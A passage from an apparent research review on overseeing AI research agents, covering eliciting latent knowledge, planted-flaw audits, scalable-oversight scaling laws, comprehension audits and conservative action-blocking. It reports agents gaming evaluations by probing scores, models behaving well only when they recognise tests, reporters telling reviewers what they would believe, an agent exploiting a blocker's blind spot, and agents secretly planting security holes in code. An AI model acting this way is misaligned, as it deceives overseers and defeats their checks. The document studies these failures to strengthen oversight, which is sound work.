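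Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up calls it one of the best. The researchers suspect they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences too crudely, by making it answer with a single letter. In Anthropic's later study of repairs for alignment failures, a method that agents had found stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger, so such methods don't always fail on larger models.

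The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some found correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others ran the programs they were supposed to evaluate, or noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited such patterns also scored well on test questions the researchers had chosen to differ from the training data, such as harder programming problems. A method can therefore pass a test of transfer without getting the student to use its knowledge.

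Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many fields could eventually train agents to evaluate research that is hard to verify. The coding and Sonnet 4 results suggest that the agents haven't found such a method yet. People would also have to choose the method using tasks with known answers and then trust it on tasks without them.

### Do easy questions prepare a model for hard ones?

Easy-to-hard training has the advantage that every label can be correct. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how far its benefits extend. They used the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, as exam boards do for pupils. They then sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others.

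Training helped most on neighbouring difficulty levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and sometimes the model did worse than it had without training. Some earlier studies had found that training on easy questions works almost as well as training on hard ones, while others had found that the hardest questions work best.

Difficulty for models also had little to do with difficulty for people. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated moderately with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) and not at all in another (−0.08). A developer who starts with tasks that look easy to people therefore can't assume that they are easy for the agent, or know how their difficulty for the agent compares with that of the safety report.

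*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Models trained on small planning problems improved on larger ones with every training method tested except plain imitation of worked answers, though accuracy fell as the problems grew. Kordi and colleagues trained their models by imitation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

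These experiments measure whether a model can still do a task when it gets harder. But a safety report may be well within the agent's ability and still be too hard for people to judge, in which case the question is whether the agent will give its honest opinion. Some researchers have tried to obtain that opinion without labels, by looking for a set of answers that are consistent according to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this method identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog with 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels and well above the estimated 60% for people. But when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because it can find only distinctions that are already salient to the model.

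Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods, along with easy-to-hard training, in three less convenient conditions:

- Some data contained a distinction more prominent than truth. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
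- Some training sets were lopsided. In one, 99% or even all of the computer commands were safe, although the test was to spot malicious ones.
- Some questions had no definite answer. The researchers mixed political opinions with mathematics problems to see whether the methods would show less confidence about the opinions.

No method did reliably well in any of these conditions, and combining several methods helped only partly. A developer studying safety reports could face all three conditions, because dangerous models may be rare in the training data, some questions may have no clear answer yet, and whether a reviewer would approve a report may be a more prominent distinction than whether the report is true.

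### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why correct training data may not be enough. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the system must in some sense represent this to predict the picture accurately. The developer wants the reporter to reveal the tampering.

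The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which puts the information the system holds into words. It could instead learn to be a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
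| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The developer can use only the first two situations in training, where both rules always give the right answer. More examples of the same kind would not change which rule is more likely, because both fit the data perfectly. Which one the reporter learns depends on which is easier for the training process to find. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation in which people who watch the video can't see the failure.

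Labelling mistakes push training towards the human simulator and away from the direct translator. If people label 1,000 videos and a hidden trick fools them in ten, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels while the direct translator matches 990. Better-equipped labellers would make fewer mistakes, but a reporter that simulated those labellers would still fit all the data.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. In their first result, the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is then dishonest, because it gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training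 method that selects agents only by their performance in training may then produce a dishonest one.

The second theorem shows that training may fail, but not how often. A method could still avoid this failure by looking inside the model, or by favoring the honest rule for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developer think about the world in the same terms. They expect more difficulties without this assumption, because an agent may have no concept that matches the question.

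### Attempts to break the tie

One proposal is to reward a reporter for giving more varied answers. A human simulator must give the same answer whenever two situations look the same to people, but a direct translator's answers also depend on what the camera misses, so they vary more. However, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a dishonest reporter can easily produce variation too. It can use the system's hidden knowledge as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories that a person might believe after watching the video, so its answers vary with the hidden facts without reporting them.

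Another approach reads the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that the developer trains separately. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on models that researchers had deliberately trained to make systematic errors. The models made these errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains. The researchers trained the probes on easy questions without Bob in the prompt, which the models answered truthfully. On hard questions with Bob in the prompt, the probes could still recover much of the truth even though the models answered incorrectly.

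This is the most direct evidence that a model can represent the truth while its output is false, and that a developer can find the truth using only easy examples. However, the researchers built the falsehood in with a single keyword, and they could tell that the probe worked because they knew the right answers. A developer who used a probe to judge whether the next model is safe would not know whether the probe was detecting what is true or what a reviewer would believe.

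*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model, during training, how good the oversight of each example is. The oversight ranges from poor to good, and once the model is in use, the developer asks it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. If the model learns that better evaluators reward more accurate answers, it may extend the pattern to an ideal one. But the training data contain no ideal evaluator, so the model might instead give the answer that a very careful person with the usual blind spots would reward.

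### Three conditions for a substitute task

Bowkis and colleagues call the task that the developer cares about the true task, and the easier one used in training the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. They argue that this works only if three things hold:

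1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This connection survives the move from training to real use.
3. The agent's performance itself survives that move.

An agent could meet the third condition and fail the second. Suppose that in training it predicts the results of honesty tests with 95% accuracy, and those tests measure honesty well. The next model can recognise the tests and behaves well during them. The agent correctly predicts that the model will pass, so its accuracy stays at 95%. But the agent may now design experiments that the model will also recognise, and we couldn't detect this from the agent's score on the proxy.

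Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the first condition. They consider the move to real use less of a problem, partly because developers can keep training the agent on new data as it works. This training should keep the agent good at predicting test results, since anyone can compare its predictions with the results once they arrive. But it won't repair the connection to the true task unless somebody can tell that an experiment failed to reveal dishonesty.

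They see two ways to find out whether a proxy is good enough. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or people could get better at judging the true task, for instance with debate, and check a sample of the agent's work. They also suggest comparing proxies on research projects that finished after the agent's training data ends. The agent would have to make the same difficult judgements as the original researchers, but the developer would already know how the projects turned out.

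### Is broad training enough?

Some optimists expect the problem to go away as developers train agents on a wider range of tasks, most of them checkable. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this view to a February 2026 conversation between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The obvious evidence for the view is that models already do well at some tasks with no clear criteria, such as writing.

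Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a poor example because developers can train models directly on people's fairly reliable judgments of writing, or on the model's own criticism. Models may therefore write well because they were trained on writing, so their good writing isn't evidence that training on mathematics or code carries over.

Their reply removes the best-known evidence for the optimists' claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. Broad training should at least make an agent more capable. It should also eliminate many wrong rules. For example, an agent that sorted statements by political leaning would fail at mathematics and code.

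Training could even penalize the human simulator, an agent that reports what reviewers would believe, if developers choose the tasks well. Some questions have answers that most reviewers would get wrong but that an experiment later settled. If 50 of 1,000 training questions are like this and the labels come from the experiments, the human simulator gets only 950 right. Ordinary checkable tasks don't penalize it, because people's beliefs match the truth. A developer who wants honesty to carry over to tasks people can't judge should therefore collect questions on which experts were confidently wrong, and not just add more tasks.

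The agent could still learn to predict what the experiments will show rather than to report everything it knows. The difference hardly matters for most scientific questions, but it matters for the next model's safety if that model would pass every experiment in the developer's collection and misbehave afterwards. The optimists would have better evidence if an agent that had never received human grades on open-ended research judged recently completed projects more accurately than experts had before the results came in.

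## Testing the oversight before relying on it

A developer can measure how often a reviewer approves wrong reports by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with the right answers. But nobody has the right answer for the conclusion of a safety report. If somebody did, the developer could use it as the reward and wouldn't need the reviewer. Critics, debates and training on easier tasks don't remove this problem, because any of them could fail without anyone noticing.

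Every test of oversight uses a substitute task, where somebody knows the answer but the reviewer does not. Questions that experts have already settled are the easiest to find, so a developer can start with those before training begins. Finished research projects are closer to the real work but scarcer. During training, the developer can plant flaws in the agent's reports and count how many the reviewer catches.

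### Experts who hold back the answers

Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching in 2021. It needs a model with more knowledge of a subject than one group of people and less than another. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Doctors grade the advice only after the untrained group decides it is good enough. The group is in much the same position as a developer supervising a model with more knowledge than any person, except that the doctors can reveal the mistakes.

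*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version run at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level. Another five answered 100 reading questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. All questions were multiple choice with four options.

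| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model often made mistakes, but people still did much better with it than without it. Some asked it about each option in a new conversation, so that one wrong answer wouldn't influence the next.

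For a developer, it matters more whether the participants knew when they were right. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A developer who accepted only those 84 answers would still have accepted about 16 wrong ones.

The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well without the model. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real supervision, but accuracy hardly improved from the first half to the second.

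Newer experiments have kept the hidden answers but replaced free conversation with critics and debates. Their results, described earlier, are mixed. The benefit varies so much that a developer has to test the particular reviewers, models and instructions it plans to use.

A sandwiching test also covers only the gap between non-experts and experts. A developer who needs to supervise work beyond the best experts has to assume that a method that closed this gap will also close a larger one.

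### Finished research that the model has not seen

Unlike exam questions, research projects require someone to decide what an experiment shows. The recently finished projects that Bowkis and colleagues would use to compare training proxies can also test reviewers. The developer gives the agent a project's notes, code and early results and asks it to continue the work. Reviewers then grade the agent's conclusions without knowing how the project turned out. Bowkis and colleagues would also have non-experts work on such problems with agents' help, to find out which team structures and ways of reviewing reproduce the correct results. These are proposals, so nobody yet knows how well reviewers would do.

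The agent mustn't have access to the outcome. An early draft of the paper may be in its training data, or it may find the published version on the web. Reviewers may also remember the result, so it is safer to choose them from a neighbouring field. The developer should also include projects whose results surprised specialists, because a reviewer who approves whatever sounds plausible will score well on projects whose results everyone expected.

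Suitable projects are scarce, especially for the newest agents, whose training data ends most recently. If reviewers judge 18 of 20 projects correctly, the 95% confidence interval for their true error rate runs from about 1% to 32%. An older agent allows a larger sample, but its mistakes are probably easier to catch. Finished projects also tend to involve a question that somebody could settle, unlike the safety report.

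### Planted flaws and their arithmetic

A planted flaw is an error that the developer inserts into a report on purpose. For example, the developer could take a sound report on an honesty test, delete the control experiment, and put the report in the reviewer's normal queue. The developer then knows what is wrong with the report, even though this kind of work has no answer key.

Planting flaws in everyday work also tests the oversight that people actually achieve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the capacity for oversight, which people may fall short of because of cost or negligence. A reviewer who catches every flaw in a two-hour test may miss many when given five minutes per report.

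The arithmetic is the same as for the audit of 60 reports described earlier. If a reviewer misses 1% of flaws, and the flaws are independent, the chance of catching all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the reviewer catches all 300, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. When the reviewer misses none of n flaws, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

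| Flaws planted | Flaws missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The planted flaws have to differ from one another. If the developer writes ten flaws and copies each into thirty reports, the test is closer to one with ten flaws, and a perfect score only limits the miss rate to about 26%. The developer also needs to include carefully verified reports, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted flaw. Reviewers shouldn't know which reports are part of the test, and the developer has to remove the flawed ones before anyone acts on them.

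### Why the limit may not hold after training

The 1% limit applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and training changes which flaws the agent makes. Suppose that before training, 99.5% of its flaws are of a visible type that the reviewer always catches, and 0.5% are of a hidden type that the reviewer never catches. The developer plants 300 flaws drawn at random from this mixture. There is a 22% chance that none is hidden. If so, the reviewer gets a perfect score, and the developer correctly concludes that the miss rate is below 1%.

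The agent then trains on the reviewer's approval. In the reweighting formula used earlier, b measures how strongly training favours approval. At b = 5, the hidden type makes up 43% of the agent's flaws, and at b = 10 it makes up 99%. The reviewer is as good as before, but at b = 10 it misses almost every flaw the agent makes.

A developer can plant flaws that are closer to the ones training selects, for example by putting into new reports the kinds of mistake that reviewers have missed before and somebody found later. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Chan and colleagues propose regularly analysing past defects, including how much review each one had and how long it took to discover. Planting known kinds of mistake still leaves out any that nobody has ever found.

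Developers can also deliberately search for flaws that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose that a red team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a blue team uses its own agents to look for them. A developer could go further and train a separate copy of the research agent to insert flaws, rewarding it whenever a model of the reviewer approves the result. This copy would search for the reviewer's blind spots much as ordinary training does, but it would record each flaw it inserted. The developer would then show the most successful flaws to human reviewers. Because the copy is trained to deceive, it should stay isolated and never do real research.

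Some errors are hard to plant because nobody knows how to construct them. The developer can instead take a small model it has trained to lie and ask the research agent to argue that the model is honest. The developer then knows that the agent's conclusion is false without having to find the error in its argument.

Wherever the test's flaws come from, the developer has to repeat the test throughout training, with flaws based on the agent's latest work. If the reviewer approves more of the agent's work while also missing more of the test's flaws, the agent is probably learning to get past the reviewer.

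### How success changes with the capability gap

A reviewer who can supervise today's agent may not be able to supervise the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen model becomes stronger. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. Each model got one rating as overseer and another as opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess:

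chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo rating. They proposed that the game rating is flat below some minimum of general ability, g₁, where a model can't really play, rises in a straight line between g₁ and a second point, g₂, and is flat again above g₂, where the model already plays as well as possible. They call this relation a double ReLU, after a function used in neural networks. The flat, rising and flat parts all appeared in a simple counting game. In the oversight games, the important feature is the slope of the line for each side.

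| Game | Overseer's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find one secret killer | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden behaviour in a program | The attacker improves faster | 10.0% |
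| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The monitor improves, the AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate's result of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time, even though it looks much better than the other results.

Engels and colleagues calculated the estimates in the last column from the fitted lines, not from games between models 400 points apart. The estimates are for a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' chances of success together and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

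A chain of intermediate models can make oversight better or worse, depending on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose both sides' game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. If overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. Without that advantage, it succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

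The percentages are poor forecasts. The 14 models date from early 2025 or earlier and span only 274 points of general ability, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. Researchers also told the opponents to misbehave, whereas an agent trained on approval may develop subtler faults. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

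A developer can plant flaws written by agents of different abilities, give them all to the same reviewers, and plot the miss rate against the agents' ability. If the reviewers catch 99% of one agent's flaws but caught a larger share from the two next-weaker agents, the trend is worrying, even if 99% is good enough today.

### Comprehension audits

Tests that use known flaws or answer keys check whether verdicts are correct. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research still understand it. Someone who approves an agent's work without understanding it can't correct much, even if the approval process runs well.

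Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as little evidence that anyone inspected the agent's output. They study the work before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles the oral examination of a thesis. The team may use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers.

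To pass, the team must show a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process. At least one member must answer each question adequately, though different members can answer different questions. The team must also show that it is familiar with the findings and analysis and has considered them properly. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't. A gap in a less important part leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. A serious gap in an important part is a failure, and the developer must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the gap.

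The arithmetic used for planted flaws also gives the number of audits needed. If 10% of projects would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. These numbers assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, a developer with a 10% failure rate also needs 45 audits to have a 90% chance of finding one.

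No laboratory has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues offer indirect evidence from AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This is very roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on almost three times as much code. The drop suggests that reviewers' attention is stretched, but comments are only a proxy for understanding, and open-source projects may differ from the leading laboratories.

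A pilot could also be hard to interpret. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, if auditors found no gaps in understanding, either the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect when they don't. A developer could find out which by secretly including a few teams that have only read an AI-written summary of the work. If auditors pass those teams, the audit isn't testing understanding.

A more basic limit is that the audit's grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. A team could explain every detail of an honesty test, wrongly conclude that the next model is safe, and still pass. Auditors should mention such an error in their recommendations, but they can do so only if they notice it.

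### A safety case that relied on untested oversight

Developers sometimes rely on human oversight in a safety argument without having tested it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind assumed that the usual oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do it.

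Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for that assumption. DeepMind's paper did not specify who reviews what, who can refuse approval, how quickly anyone can step in, or how to shut the system down. The reviewers also point to severe harm that occurred under ordinary oversight without any stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35–56% of cases, which is another reason for doubt.

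The tests of the model were also less varied than they appeared. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, and Barrett and colleagues estimate that there were only about three distinct tests. This is another instance of the problem of copied flaws.

A reader of DeepMind's safety case had no way to check whether the oversight worked. The review doesn't show that the oversight was weak. The six reviewers worked mainly from published documents, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also praise the company for publishing it. A developer that relies on its own reviewers should be able to give those reviewers' measured miss rate.

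### What should stop the project

A developer should set the thresholds before running the tests, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. If a result misses its threshold, the developer should stop training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts and stop using the agent's reports to approve releases until a repeat of the test with new material meets the threshold.

| Test | Good result | Misleading result | Result that should stop the project |
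|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-held answers | Reviewers with help come close to the experts and know when they are unsure | Accuracy improves, but many near-certain verdicts are wrong | Help makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate |
| Finished research | Reviewers reject wrong conclusions, including ones that specialists once believed | A high score on projects with expected outcomes, or ones the agent had read about | Reviewers approve wrong conclusions about as often as right ones |
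| Planted flaws | Few misses on varied flaws based on the trained agent's own work, and few sound reports rejected | A perfect score on copies of a few flaws, or on flaws planted only before training | The miss rate and approval rise together during training |
| Capability gap | The miss rate stays low as agents get stronger | A low miss rate for one agent, with no others tested | The trend puts the next agent's miss rate above the agreed limit |
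| Comprehension audit | The team explains its work unaided, and auditors fail teams that have only read a summary | Answers learned after the work was approved, or a clear explanation of a wrong conclusion | Nobody can explain a test on which the safety report depends |
| External review of the safety case | Outsiders can see who reviews what, how fast they can act and how often they miss flaws | A general statement that human oversight is in place | The developer can't show that the oversight it describes was operating |

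## Limiting irreversible actions and deciding when to stop

A bad test result helps only if the developer can still act on it. If a research agent can delete the only copy of some data or send a model's weights to an outside server, a single error may do lasting harm before any reviewer finds out. The developer can rule out some of these actions, for example by letting the agent work only on copies. The agent's work requires others, so someone has to decide case by case whether to allow them.

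### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person screen a learning agent's actions in three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, the person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

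Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defences. The blocker prevented all of these events in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but never to zero.

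An earlier blocker for Road Runner had failed much worse. An agent can score more in the game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The blocker presumably didn't recognise the danger there, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. Training had rewarded the agent for finding the blocker's mistakes, much as it rewards an agent for finding a frozen reward model's mistakes.

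Penalties alone didn't prevent catastrophes either. Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were never blocked, kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten the penalty for entering the forbidden zone once it stopped going there.

The blocker also needs examples of catastrophes, and collecting them takes human time:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

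For Pong, a person had to watch the agent for about 4.4 hours to train the blocker (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. So the safer an agent is, the longer a person has to watch it to train a blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest shortening this time by using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes.

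Blocking depends on an overseer who recognises the catastrophe. The researchers chose only events that a person could see coming and avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. A research agent that picks a weak honesty test does nothing that looks dangerous, and the harm may come months later, when the developer releases the model. If a reviewer would approve the test, a blocker trained on that reviewer's decisions will let it through too. Blocking therefore works well against actions such as deleting data or opening a network connection, but poorly against wrong conclusions.

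### Agents that ask before a possible trap

Nobody can watch every action of a large fleet of agents. An agent needs less watching if it asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and Plaut proposes that it do nothing or follow a safe routine until the mentor answers. The theorems described earlier show that such an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking about a share of its decisions that approaches zero, even where mistakes are permanent.

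An agent can still ask many questions even if the share of decisions it asks about shrinks toward zero. If the number of questions over T decisions grew as T^0.75, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 questions in its first 10,000 decisions, a rate of 10%. The rate would fall to 1% only after 100 million decisions and a million questions.

The theorems also assume that what the agent learned in one situation applies to similar ones, and that the agent can measure exactly how similar any two situations are. Plaut calls exact measurement unrealistic. It would be especially hard for safety reports, because two reports could match almost word for word and differ only in whether the model recognised the test. An agent that compared their texts would treat them as similar and not ask for help.

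Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proved a related result in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent considers a set of possible models of the world and plans for the worst of them. If the set is large enough, the agent very probably never causes an unprecedented kind of event. It also learns to do at least about as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. No computer could run this agent in full.

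An agent without a mentor can decline to act. Plaut describes a theorem about such an agent, from work with a colleague, Liaw. The agent always declines in situations too far from its training. In closer ones, it acts until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm. But the proof assumes that rewards fall gradually as situations become less familiar, so the theorem doesn't cover traps that look almost the same as safe situations.

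A simple version of this caution already works with language models. In an experiment with 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, researchers told the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The researchers didn't compare this with a prompt that just asked for care, so the option to quit may not be what helped. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, so although developers can use asking to train a cooperative agent, they can't rely on it to catch one that hides its aims.

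### Caution that adjusts to past harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let several weak overseers restrain a stronger agent without asking them which action is best. The agent proposes some actions and gives each a score U. One option is always a safe baseline, a₀, such as doing nothing. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ, and the penalty Δ measures how far an action's scores differ from those of the baseline:

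Δ(a) = sum over overseers of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), so a larger λ means more caution. After each action it observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss that the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose the agent scores a bold action at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.3, and the bold action's penalty is 2. At λ = 0.2, the agent chooses the bold action, which scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 after the penalty. The action causes harm, with a loss of 1. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 to 0.485, and the agent would now choose the baseline. Each harmless step then lowers λ by 0.015. After 13 of them, λ is 0.29, and the agent would take the bold action again.

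One harmful step raises λ by 19 times as much as a harmless step lowers it, so λ stays level when one step in twenty does harm. This is how the method keeps to its 5% target. Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps

average loss ≤ α + [ (λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1 ] ÷ n

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is a level above which the agent always takes the baseline. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the extra term is 11 ÷ n, which is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

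The method requires a baseline that never does harm, and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from the baseline. The system must also learn about each loss. If it learns of a loss up to D steps late, the bound grows by D ÷ n, which soon becomes small. But if people never notice half of the harmful actions, the method holds the noticed harm at 5% while the real rate is about 10%.

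The bound also does not protect against a single disaster. Even with α set to zero, it allows up to 11 full losses in this example before λ is high enough to prevent more. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and that developers should also monitor individual actions to catch these.

They tested it on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch over ten calls, seeing only four random files from the project. The baseline was the least thorough patch, which never had a planted security hole.

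| Rule for choosing the patch | Patches with a planted hole | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix with as many holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method came close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers helped, because the system learned after every choice whether the patch had a hole. The last column estimates the results for a developer who ignores the overseers and accepts the most thorough patch on randomly chosen issues, at a rate that lets through the same number of holes. Using the overseers' advice solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than this. Most of the safety therefore came from limiting how often the agent's choice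 was accepted.

The overseers may have been more useful in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 10% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the agent's reward fell only from 54.0 to 49.0, though rewards varied a lot between runs.

### How much damage live supervisors prevented

An overseer that foresees a harmful action must also know what to do instead. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would succeed.

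The researchers could restore the simulation to any earlier moment, so for each intervention they let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. They measured the intervention's effect as the difference in success rates. The comparison is needed because an agent may recover without help on a second try. The test covered 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and subtracts five points for each interruption.

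| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
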